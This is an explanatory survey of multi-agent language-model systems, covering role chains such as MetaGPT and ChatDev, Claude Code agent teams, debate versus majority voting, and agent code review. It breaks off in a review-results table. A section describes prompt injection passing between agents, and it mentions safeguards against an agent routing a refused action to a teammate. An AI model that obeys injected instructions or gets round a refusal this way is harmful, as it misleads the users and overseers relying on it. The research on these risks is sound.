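# Review and debate among language-model agents, and the attacks their communication makes possible

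## How language-model agents divide work and exchange messages

A language model takes text as input and produces text that continues it. Developers turn such a model into an *agent* by giving it a role, such as code reviewer, a memory of the conversation and, often, tools such as a web search, a file editor or a terminal for running commands. Since about 2023, researchers and software companies have set several agents to work on the same job. One agent may plan while others write and test, or several may answer the same question, read each other's answers and argue. Designers hope that agents will do better work when they specialize, finish sooner by working in parallel, and catch each other's mistakes.

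Agents cooperate by reading each other's messages and acting on them. An adversary who controls one agent, or just a document that one agent will open, can therefore get text to the others. A team's benefits and its vulnerability to attack both depend on who sends what to whom and what the receiver does with it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe an agent by four parts: a language model that does the reasoning, a set of actions (calls to tools), a memory, and a decision function $\pi$ that picks the next action from the history so far. The agent works in a loop. At step $t$ it has a history $h_t$ and chooses an action $\alpha_t = \pi(h_t)$. The environment returns an observation $o_t$, for example the results of a search, and the program that runs the agent appends both to the history:

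$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

The history begins with the task. When the history outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at one time, the program truncates it. Apart from what the model learned in training, the agent has only the information in this history.

### From sender to receiver

Suppose a tester agent finds a fault and writes to a programmer agent: "The date parser fails on leap years. Fix it before you merge." Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, an undated manual page for a team feature in its coding tool, describes how such a message is delivered. The program writes the message to a file that serves as the recipient's mailbox, checks the entry's format, and delivers it automatically. The text is then added to the programmer agent's input.

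The tester's message joins the role description, the user's request, file contents, and tool output in the model's input, which the model processes as one sequence. The message's first sentence is information and its second is an instruction, but both arrive as text. A conventional program can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both in a single input and has to infer from the wording and context which passages to obey.

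Agents on a team need to act on one another's requests. A programmer agent that ignored every request from the tester, for example, would be useless. But this also makes *prompt injection* possible, in which somebody places text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text may be in a web page or file that an agent opens while working, or in a message from another agent. An agent that mistakes the text for part of its job may repeat it in its own messages.

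Developers can label a message with its origin. Claude Code, for example, labels a message sent by another Claude session as coming from that session and not from the user. Anthropic also adds rules that an agent cannot give consent on the user's behalf or get around a refusal by passing the refused action to a teammate. Because the label is just more text in the model's input, it helps only as far as the model gives it weight.

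### Chains of roles: MetaGPT and ChatDev

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) divides work among agents by copying the procedures of a software company. A product manager agent turns the user's request into a requirements document. An architect agent turns the requirements into a list of files, data structures and interfaces, and a project manager agent divides the design into tasks. An engineer agent writes the code, and a quality-assurance agent writes test cases for it.

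In the system built by Hong and colleagues, agents exchange documents in a fixed format instead of chatting. They chose this design because free conversation distorts information as it passes from one agent to the next. Each document goes into a shared pool. An agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs and starts work once it has received everything it depends on.

In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code only by reading it, and they overlooked errors. The designers then had the engineer agent write and run tests, compare any failure with the requirements and the design, and repair the code, retrying at most three times. They credit this loop with a gain of 5.4 percentage points on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. With the loop, MetaGPT solved 87.7% of MBPP and 85.9% of a similar set called HumanEval at the first attempt. Results on such short exercises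 are weak evidence of whether five roles help to build a whole program.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses agents to write whole programs from short descriptions, and was tested on 1,200 of them. It divides the work into three successive phases, design, coding and testing, and splits these into five subtasks. In each subtask, two agents hold a dialogue in which an instructor says what to do and an assistant proposes a solution. The assistant may first reverse the roles and ask for details, such as the exact name of a missing software library. The dialogue ends after ten rounds, or once two successive revisions leave the code unchanged. Only the agreed solution, without the conversation that led to it, is passed to the next phase.

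The testing phase consists of a review, in which one agent reads the code and asks for changes, and a system test, in which the agents run the program and use the error messages to fix it. Qian and colleagues measured what each stage added by stopping the chain at successive points. The share of programs that ran was 77% after the first draft, 74% after a pass to fill in missing code, 81% after review and 88% after system testing. The overall quality scores at those points were 0.251, 0.369, 0.372 and 0.395. Running the code raised the score more than reading it did, which is consistent with MetaGPT's results. Deleting the role descriptions from the agents' prompts lowered the score to 0.221, a much larger drop than leaving out both review and testing caused.

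The score is somewhat questionable because none of its three components tests whether a program does what the user wanted. It multiplies the share of programs without placeholder code, the share that run, and a measure of how closely the code resembles the request as text. ChatDev scored much higher than GPT-Engineer, a single agent that scored 0.142, while MetaGPT scored only slightly higher, at 0.152. All three used GPT-3.5, but GPT-Engineer used about 7,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per program, ChatDev about 22,900 and MetaGPT about 29,300. It is therefore unclear whether ChatDev did better than GPT-Engineer because it divided the work among agents or because it used about three times as many tokens.

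### A team in use in 2026

Claude Code's agent teams, which Anthropic still labels experimental and leaves off by default, are more loosely organised. The user describes a job in ordinary language to one session, the lead. The lead starts other sessions as teammates, each with its own context window, and gives each a written brief. Teammates load the project's standing instructions but not the lead's conversation, so they don't have any details the lead leaves out of the brief.

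A lead agent and its teammates share a task list. Each task is pending, in progress or complete, and a teammate cannot claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. The lead can assign tasks, or a teammate that has finished its task takes the next free one. Any teammate can message any other by name. When a teammate stops, it notifies the lead and attaches its final answer, and the lead combines the results.

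Anthropic's manual suggests using such a team for review and debate. In the review example, three teammates read the same proposed change to a program: one looks for security problems, one for slow code, and one for gaps in the tests. In the debate example, five teammates investigate a fault with no obvious cause. Each takes a different explanation and tries to disprove the others'. The stated reason is that a lone investigator tends to stop at the first plausible explanation. The manual gives no measurements to support this advice. A user can also attach small programs to the task list that run when a teammate marks a task complete and can reject the completion.

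In Claude Code, a teammate that starts in planning mode must send its plan to the lead for approval before it may edit anything. Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead examining it, so the approval does not count as a review. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the ordinary permission checks.

### The orchestrator and the communication structure

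The lead in Claude Code is an *orchestrator*, the agent or program that assigns tasks, routes messages and often produces the final output. Kim and colleagues add that the orchestrator's rules determine how to combine the agents' outputs, whether it may overrule them, what memory lasts from one round to the next, and when to stop. An orchestrator need not be a language model. MetaGPT, for example, coordinates its agents mostly through a fixed workflow order.

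Who can send messages to whom is the team's *communication structure*. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, write it as a directed graph $G = (V, E)$. $V$ is the set of agents and $E$ a set of ordered pairs, where $(u, v) \in E$ means here that agent $u$ can send a message to agent $v$. Three shapes recur:

- In a **chain**, each agent receives from one predecessor and sends to one successor, except that the first agent has no predecessor and the last no successor. With $n$ agents there are $n-1$ links.
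- In a **tree**, one agent at the root receives from nobody above it and every other agent receives from exactly one. A tree also has $n-1$ links. An orchestrator with a row of workers beneath it is the simplest case. In working systems the workers also send results back up, which adds a link in the other direction for each one.
- In a **fully connected** group, every agent can send to every other, so there are $n(n-1)$ links.

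Five agents have 4 links in a chain, 4 downward links in a tree and 20 links in a fully connected group. Researchers use these labels loosely. For example, the hierarchical systems that Huang and colleagues study also let lower-level agents talk to each other, which a strict tree does not allow.

The routes that messages take between agents can differ from the order in which the agents work. MetaGPT's roles work in sequence, but any agent can retrieve any document from the shared pool. In Claude Code, the lead assigns work to its teammates, but any member of the team can message any other. Working out how far a false or hostile message could travel therefore requires tracing the message routes, because the division of work reveals only some of them. How the agents are connected also affects how much damage a bad message does once it arrives.

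### Which tasks gain from a team

The early systems gave little evidence on whether splitting a task helps, because a team usually used more text than the single agent it was compared with. To remove that advantage, Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so a single agent got more rounds of reasoning to compensate for working alone. They tested 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025.

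The table gives the average success rate of a single agent on each benchmark, and the relative change when a team replaced it. The independent agents never communicate; a program joins their outputs. The other team has an orchestrator.

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Team with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
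| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Fully connected teams did somewhat better on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%), but 41.5% worse on planning. The mean change across all benchmarks and designs was −0.3%, though few individual results were close to that average. The results for software repair and command-line work are the least reliable because each combination ran on only 20 tasks.

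Records of the runs suggest why finance and planning came out so differently. A financial question divides naturally. One agent read news and regulation, another read company filings, a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined the findings. A single agent had skimmed a few sources one after another. Making an object in Minecraft takes about three steps, each dependent on the one before. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the agent that did the crafting was needed, and the others used up budget on messages.

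Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tends to lower the result. Four of the six benchmarks clearly fit the rule. Office tasks fit less well, since a single agent solved 62.9% of them and a fully connected team still did slightly better. The statistical support is also thin. The rule rests on a regression term that combines single-agent success with team size, and that term is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for all the results coming from just six benchmarks. The idea is plausible, and if it holds, teams will add less as models get stronger, but the 45% threshold itself is not reliable.

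For questions that agents answer by reasoning alone, the case against splitting is stronger. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, begin with a result from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent has in its context, and $M$ the messages that a team derives from $C$. Since $M$ is computed from $C$, it cannot carry more information about the answer than $C$ does:

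$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

An agent that sees only other agents' summaries has at best the information in the full context $C$, and usually less. This argument assumes that a single agent would make good use of all of $C$ and that the messages contain nothing that was not already in $C$.

The experiment used questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding a person's birthplace and then the founder of that city's university. It capped the tokens a system could spend on reasoning and compared one agent with five team designs, including a chain of workers and a two-agent debate. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct across four models and two sets of questions. The debate, the best of the teams, reached 38.8%, and the chain reached 37.9%. At 10,000 tokens, most of the gap had closed, with 42.6% for the single agent and 42.3% for a team of parallel specialists.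 Teams clearly outperformed the single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for much reasoning. On the harder set of questions, though, debate often came first with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, there were 124 questions that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the chain got right. The chain explored about twice as many people and places as the single agent and drifted from the question. In 23 of the 124 questions it lost, the correct answer appeared in its reasoning but was dropped before the end.

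To test what happens when the single agent cannot use its context well, Tran and Kiela also replaced part of the input with random words. The single agent stayed ahead of the chain with 30% replaced but fell behind with 70% replaced, apparently because working in stages helped the chain filter out the noise. Their agents had no tools. The inequality does not apply to an agent that runs its own searches, because it brings in facts that were never in the shared context. The other study's large gain in financial analysis came from work that involved such searches.

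### What a team costs

Teams of agents take more turns than a single agent, even with equal budgets. Kim and colleagues counted an average of 7.2 reasoning turns for a single agent, 11.4 for independent agents, 26.1 for fully connected teams, 27.7 for teams with an orchestrator, and 44.3 for teams that combine an orchestrator with direct exchange between workers. From these counts they derive an "overhead" of 58% to 515%, which measures extra turns, although their text at one point presents it as extra tokens. They also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for a single agent and 21.5 for a team with an orchestrator. Since the two succeeded almost equally often, these figures imply that the team used about three times as many tokens. That is hard to reconcile with equal budgets unless the budgets excluded some of the text, perhaps what agents reread at every turn. It is clear enough that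 teams use more tokens, but not how many more.

Turns also grow faster than the team. In the curve Kim and colleagues fitted, turns rise roughly with the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling a team more than triples its turns. They estimate that under a fixed budget, a team of more than three or four agents leaves each one too little for its own reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the efficient size for building web applications higher, at about eight agents, where token use per agent is lowest. Total token use kept rising as the team grew, however, and low token use per agent does not show that the application is better. Anthropic advises starting with three to five teammates. It recommends a single session, or simple helpers that only report back, when the steps depend on each other or several agents would have to edit the same file.

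## How debate works and when it improves answers

In *multi-agent debate*, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. An *aggregation* rule, such as a majority vote or a judge's decision, then turns the final answers into one output.

A debating group could answer more accurately than a single agent for two reasons. It collects several answers, so the majority can outvote an occasional mistake. Its members also discuss those answers, so one agent may find another's error. Discussing answers takes more computation than collecting them, so it matters how much each improves accuracy.

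### The procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the version that many later studies use. It has $N$ agents, normally copies of one model, and $T$ rounds of revision:

1. Each agent $i$ receives the question and writes an answer with its reasoning, $y_{i,0}$, without seeing the others.
2. The program running the debate copies each agent's latest response into the input of all the others.
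3. Each agent reads these responses and writes an updated answer, $y_{i,t}$.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until $t = T$.
5. The program combines the final answers $y_{1,T}, \dots, y_{N,T}$ into one output, usually by majority vote.

In one of their examples, two agents had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225, and the other gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the correct solution, the first agent fixed its count of rubies but still miscounted the emeralds and got 560. It reached 595 only after another exchange.

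Du and colleagues found that agents almost always ended up agreeing, so the final vote was rarely needed. When the wording of the request in step 3 encouraged agents to keep their own answers, they took longer to agree and their final answers were better.

A debate among $N$ agents with $T$ rounds of revision requires $N(T+1)$ answers. Before each revision, every agent reads every other agent's response, so the agents read $N(N-1)T$ copies of responses in total. With three agents and two rounds of revision, a debate requires nine answers and twelve copies, while a vote among the same agents requires three answers and no copies. Some papers count the initial independent answers as the first round.

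### Judges, panels and mixed models

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had two debaters argue against each other and a judge decide the answer. They built in disagreement because models otherwise tend to settle quickly on one solution. Two debaters who disagree cannot produce a majority, so the result depends heavily on the judge.

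ChatEval (Chan et al., 2023) evaluates text with a panel of agents, which discuss the text's quality before the system combines their verdicts. The order of speaking matters in such a panel, because an agent that speaks later has already read the others' latest views when it forms its own. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) distinguish three arrangements: all agents speak at once, they speak in turn, or they speak at once and a further agent summarizes the discussion.

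ReConcile, from Chen, Saha and Bansal, combines the votes of different models, weighted by confidence. If one agent backs an answer with a weight of 0.9 and two others back a different one with 0.4 each, the lone agent wins by 0.9 to 0.8. The weighting helps only if more confident answers are more likely to be right. When Du and colleagues asked agents how sure they were, the agents reported high confidence in every answer, even on facts where copies of the same model contradicted each other.

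### What a vote achieves without discussion

Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If three agents each answer correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is correct 78.4% of the time, even though no agent has read another's answer. A debate among the same agents with two rounds of revision would produce nine answers. A majority vote over nine independent answers would be correct 90.1% of the time, so a debate that beats a single agent may still be a poor use of computation.

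Voting amplifies whatever tendency the agents have. If they were right only 40% of the time on a question with two options, a majority vote of three would be right 35.2% of the time. With more options, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes if it gets more than any other. Choi and colleagues prove that if the correct answer is the most probable one, the vote's chance of success approaches 100% as the group grows. But their general guarantee needs large groups. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points for the correct one, it applies only above 100 agents.

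In practice, copies of one model often make the same mistakes. Suppose that half the time our three agents all give the same answer, and otherwise answer independently. The vote is then right 74.2% of the time, about half the gain that independent agents get. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, express the loss as an effective number of agents. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, then

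$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more agents can't raise that number above two. The formula applies to averaging numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes.

Du and colleagues compared debate with a vote and other baselines on three tasks, using three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. On 100 arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67.0% right, a vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On 100 school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. Debate beat the vote by only four problems on the school mathematics task, and each figure has a reported margin of error of about four points. Debate also produced better chess moves than the vote did, by a chess program's estimate.

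On a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, debate scored 71.1% and a single agent 63.9%. The experiment did not compare debate with a vote among the agents, although their letter answers would have been easy to count. In some of the recorded debates, all the agents began with wrong answers and worked their way to the right one, which a vote on their initial answers could not have done. In others, every agent ended up confidently endorsing a wrong answer.

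### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

If each of our three agents copies the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group, possibly itself, instead of discussing the question, its chance of being right becomes the share of the group that was right, which averages 70%. However many times the agents repeat this, each is still right 70% of the time. Probability theorists call a quantity a *martingale* if its expected next value always equals its current value.

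However, copying makes the vote less accurate. On a question with two options, the vote is right 78.4% of the time before copying and 71.9% after one round, because copying can, by chance, turn a majority of two into a minority. Once copying has made the group unanimous, the vote is right 70% of the time, no better than one agent.

Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that keep some of their earlier belief. Their model is equivalent to giving each agent a bag of balls, with a colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a colour at random, in proportion to the balls. It then looks at the answers of everyone it can see, itself included, and adds a ball of the matching colour for each. Suppose all three agents start with 7 balls for the correct answer and 3 for wrong ones. The group will give 2.1 correct answers on average, so the expected share of correct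 balls after one round is

$$\frac{7 + 2.1}{10 + 3} = 0.7$$

In general, if $p_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s belief in the correct answer after round $t$, and this belief equals the average among the agents it reads, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{i,t} \mid \text{beliefs after round } t-1\,] = p_{i,t-1}$$

The condition holds when all the agents start with the same beliefs and each agent reads every other agent's answers. It can fail when the agents are connected in a line or a ring, because neighbours then see different answers and their beliefs diverge.

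The more important assumption is that agents only count answers, so a careful derivation carries the same weight as a guess. If agents can recognize a good argument, more of them will switch to correct answers than to wrong ones, and expected accuracy will rise. The theorem shows what happens when agents can't recognize a good argument, but it does not establish that real agents can't.

Some simple accounting shows what debate needs to achieve. Let $p$ be the share of agents that are right before a round, $a$ the share of wrong agents that switch to the right answer, and $b$ the share of right agents that abandon it. Then

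$$p_{\text{new}} = p + a(1-p) - bp$$

Suppose a fraction $p$ of agents start out right, and debate corrects a wrong agent with probability $a$ and misleads a right agent with probability $b$. Accuracy rises only if $a/b$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$. When 70% of agents start out right, a wrong agent must be more than 2.3 times as likely to be corrected as a right agent is to be misled. When 90% start out right, it must be more than 9 times as likely. The required ratio therefore rises as agents become more accurate, even if they also get better at judging arguments.

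Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, contrast the martingale theorem with another 2025 proof, from work on debate among model judges. In that proof, agents treat each response as evidence about the idea behind the question. If at least one response fits the true idea better than any false one, the next round's expected accuracy is higher than it would be without that response. Under further conditions, the debate beats a vote on the initial answers. The two proofs are compatible because they make different assumptions about how strongly a correct response influences the agents that read it, and only experiments can show which assumption fits.

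### The test on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate on arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and choosing the better of two replies. They used five copies of a small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
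| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, fully connected, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, fully connected, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate with fewer links, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate through a central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting won on average with five answers per question, while the fully connected two-round debate needed fifteen. The results differed widely between subjects. With Qwen, voting led because of mathematics, where it scored 99.0% on arithmetic against 76.0% for the two-round debate, and 94.0% on school problems against 88.7%. Debate was level or slightly ahead on four of the other five benchmarks. For the fifth, formal logic, the paper gives two different debate scores, one above the vote and one below. With Llama, debate trailed on three of those five.

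The differences were smaller with more capable models. With three GPT-4 agents on four of the benchmarks, one round of debate always scored within a point of the vote. These results are consistent with the idea that discussion adds little, but debate might still help on harder questions, since two of the scores were already around 90% or higher.

Tracking the agents' average accuracy from round to round is also a direct test of the martingale prediction. Choi and colleagues describe this average as essentially flat. It was on most benchmarks, but Qwen's average on formal logic fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. On arithmetic, Qwen agents got 81.4% working alone but averaged only 54.0% in the first round. If that round comes after the first exchange, as the paper's notation suggests, most of the decline came before the flat stretch began, and a martingale would not predict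 such a decline.

The way answers were scored also casts doubt on the early results in favour of debate. To score an answer, a program must find it in the agent's text. When Choi and colleagues asked agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, the vote beat debate on school mathematics by 94.0% to 88.7%. With the extraction method from the 2023 experiments, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. The older method often marked correct answers wrong because it could not find them. Some of debate's apparent advantage may have come from agents picking up formatting from each other that the program could read more easily, though this comparison does not test that explanation.

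To measure how much discussion could gain if agents never gave up a correct answer, Choi and colleagues froze each agent's answer as soon as it was right. Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, six points above a simple vote. This method requires already knowing the answers, so it can't be used in practice. In a workable substitute, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. This reached 76.3% after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but still just below the simple vote.

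### When discussion lowers accuracy

The most direct test is to compare votes taken before and after the discussion. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) did this in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* with groups of three agents and two rounds of debate. They tried ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B on three benchmarks, repeating each test five times with 100 questions.

Discussion lowered the vote's accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons. On common-sense questions, it did so in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. On school mathematics, it raised accuracy in six groups, by up to 4.4 points. Many of the differences are no larger than the reported standard errors, but the consistent losses on common-sense questions are hard to attribute to chance.

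The worst case was a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents answering the MMLU exam. Llama alone scored 55.6%. Voting with the two weaker agents lowered the score to 40.0%, and debate lowered it further, to 28.0%. In a group with one agent of each model, debate raised the score from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. If one agent is much stronger than the others, letting it answer alone may be best.

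Wynn and colleagues also found that agents changed from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. This looks like *conformity*, adopting an answer because peers hold it. Telling agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not make them keep those answers more reliably.

### Debating only when agents are unsure

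Debating an answer that is already correct cannot improve it and can make it wrong, so several systems published in 2026 try to reserve debate for questions that need it.

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested how well disagreement identifies such questions. They limited every method to 960 generated tokens per question. A single agent could use all 960, a vote divided them among three answers, and a debate divided them among two debaters and a moderator who gave the verdict. The test used 150 school mathematics problems and 300 questions that require several facts.

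| Questions and model | Single answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several facts, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Several facts, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| School mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| School mathematics, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

No method was best throughout. Debate's low scores in mathematics may be partly due to the token limit, which gave each debater only 192 tokens for its first answer. The methods had the same overall limit but used different amounts of it. On the questions requiring several facts, the only ones where debate won, debates typically used between 400 and 500 tokens and votes between about 30 and 120.

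That win also combines gains and losses. Llama's debates gained 47 questions that the vote got wrong and lost 37 that it got right. A perfect rule for choosing among the three methods on each question would have scored 14.0 points higher than the best single method. Disagreement among the three votes is the obvious signal to use. Debate gained 16 questions and lost 2 when all three answers differed, but gained 17 and lost 18 when they were unanimous.

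Debating only after a three-way disagreement therefore avoids most of the losses, but misses 31 of the 47 questions that debate would have corrected. The rule beat the best fixed method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant. A fresh argument would be most valuable on questions where all the agents make the same mistake, but a rule based on disagreement cannot identify these questions because the agents agree on them.

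Yoa and colleagues use the agent's own uncertainty instead and give the agents unequal roles. In their system, LASE, a leader first answers alone, and the program accepts the answer if the model assigned high enough probabilities to its words. Otherwise a peer challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, another peer offers support and the leader revises again, with an optional appeal to an "expert" agent after that. Only the leader revises its answer in response to the others' messages.

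On 500 mathematics problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote of seven | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate among three agents | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| LASE | 87.2% | 1,100 |

LASE matched the vote with about a fifth of the tokens, and its lead of 0.8 points is four questions. With GPT-4.1 mini on the same problems, every method scored between 73.0% and 74.2%, so there was little to gain from any of them. On the hardest problems, GPT-4.1 mini reached 79.8% alone, 84.7% with a vote, 86.4% with debate and 86.6% with LASE. Running LASE five times and taking a vote raised Gemini's result to 88.0%, with about the same number of tokens as the ordinary vote.

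The unequal roles break the symmetry that the martingale theorem requires, since the leader's belief need not equal the average of the beliefs it reads. This only means that the theorem no longer applies. It doesn't show that accuracy will rise. For that, Yoa and colleagues give a separate bound:

$$\text{accuracy gain} \ge P(\text{unsure}) \times \rho \times \delta$$

Here $\rho$ (unrelated to the correlation above) is the chance that a consulted peer gives a correct response when the leader is unsure, and $\delta$ is how much such a response raises the leader's chance of being right. If the leader is unsure on 20% of questions, with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.3$, the gain is at least 3 percentage points. The proof also assumes that a peer without a correct response does no harm on average. Agents switched from right to wrong answers many times in the 2025 experiments, so this assumption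 is demanding, although a leader that consults peers only when unsure has fewer correct answers to lose.

### Keeping dissenting answers

Discussion can also fail because most of the messages repeat the majority's view. If four agents make the same argument and a fifth has found the flaw in it, each of the four reads three messages that support its view and one that opposes it. Nguyen and colleagues propose a system in which a filter agent selects the messages that disagree most with each other and with the current majority. The program forwards those messages unchanged, along with the result of the previous vote and the model's uncertainty about each response.

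They tested this on six benchmarks with four small open models. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Majority vote | Ordinary debate | Debate with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

Filtered debate beat the vote with every model, by between 1.1 and 5.9 points. The filter seems to account for much of this gain. With Qwen2.5-3B, adding only the uncertainty scores to ordinary debate gave 54.6%, and adding only the previous vote gave 57.3%. Voting was still better on some tasks, such as choosing the better of two replies, where Falcon scored 54.3% with the vote and 49.6% with filtered debate. Filtered debate also requires generating revised answers and the filter's selections, which a vote on the initial answers does not.

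Dissenting agents are usually wrong, so favouring dissent would be risky if agents merely counted messages. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. The lone agent was right in 175 (25.5%) of the 686 debates that ended in a two-to-one split. The filter's success therefore suggests that agents can sometimes tell a good dissenting argument from a bad one, at least when the majority does not drown it out.

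Another option is to keep the debate the same but change how its result is decided. Majority voting got 74.3% of these questions right, and siding with the lone agent whenever it was correct would have raised that to 84.3%. He and colleagues trained a small statistical classifier to recognize such cases from the record of the debate, including how often other agents had endorsed each side's reasoning. It overturned 48 votes, 39 correctly and 9 wrongly, for a gain of 1.7 points. They had tuned its threshold separately for each benchmark using questions with known answers, so the gain on new questions could be smaller. Their main results don't include a vote taken before the debate, so they don't show whether debating helped these three models.

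GPT-4o also read the full debates and acted as judge. It corrected 70 wrong votes but overturned 94 right ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The judge had some ability to spot a correct minority, since 43% of its reversals were right, compared with the 25.5% expected from reversing votes at random. But reversals raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

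## How agents review each other's work and how reviewers are misled

In a review, one agent checks another's work. The reviewer can err by accepting faulty work or by rejecting sound work (a false alarm). Agents can review plans, documents or each other's messages. Huang and colleagues, for example, add an Inspector agent to a team to check its members' messages. Most measurements come from reviews of code, because researchers can score a reviewer on whether it finds a known defect.

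### Three forms of review

Suppose a programmer agent adds a page to a shop's website that lets customers download an invoice by its number. Unlike an older page on the site, the new page doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the customer who asks for it, so anyone can read other people's invoices by trying different numbers.

A critic in a drafting loop reads the task and the draft code while the programmer agent is still working on the code. If the critic has a terminal, it can also run the code. On a shopping site, for example, it can log in as one customer and test whether it can open another customer's invoice. Its comments go back to the programmer agent, which decides what to change. ChatDev's review works this way. A loop can also have several critics. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), four agents each read a change once, and a single later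 pass makes the fixes. A critic can't block a change, so if the programmer agent misunderstands its comment, the flaw stays in the code.

A reviewer that accepts or rejects changes receives each one as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge new code into a shared project. It sees the changed lines, the author's description and usually the rest of the project's files. In our example, the changed lines contain only the new page, so the reviewer must open the older page to learn that the site normally checks who owns an invoice. Some systems let the reviewer run tests in a terminal, while others let it only read and search. If a program acts on the verdict, accepting the change merges it immediately.

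In a panel, several reviewers check the same pull request, and a program merges it only if they all accept. One reviewer that opens the older page is enough to stop the faulty change, but any reviewer's mistaken objection also blocks a sound one. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 25% of flaws and wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes. If their errors are independent, the panel misses $0.25^3 \approx 1.6\%$ of flaws and rejects $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$ of sound changes.

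### How much reviewers catch

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a single round of review on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer read it and submitted either the original or a corrected version. The reviewer could not run the code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed the tests.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
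|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

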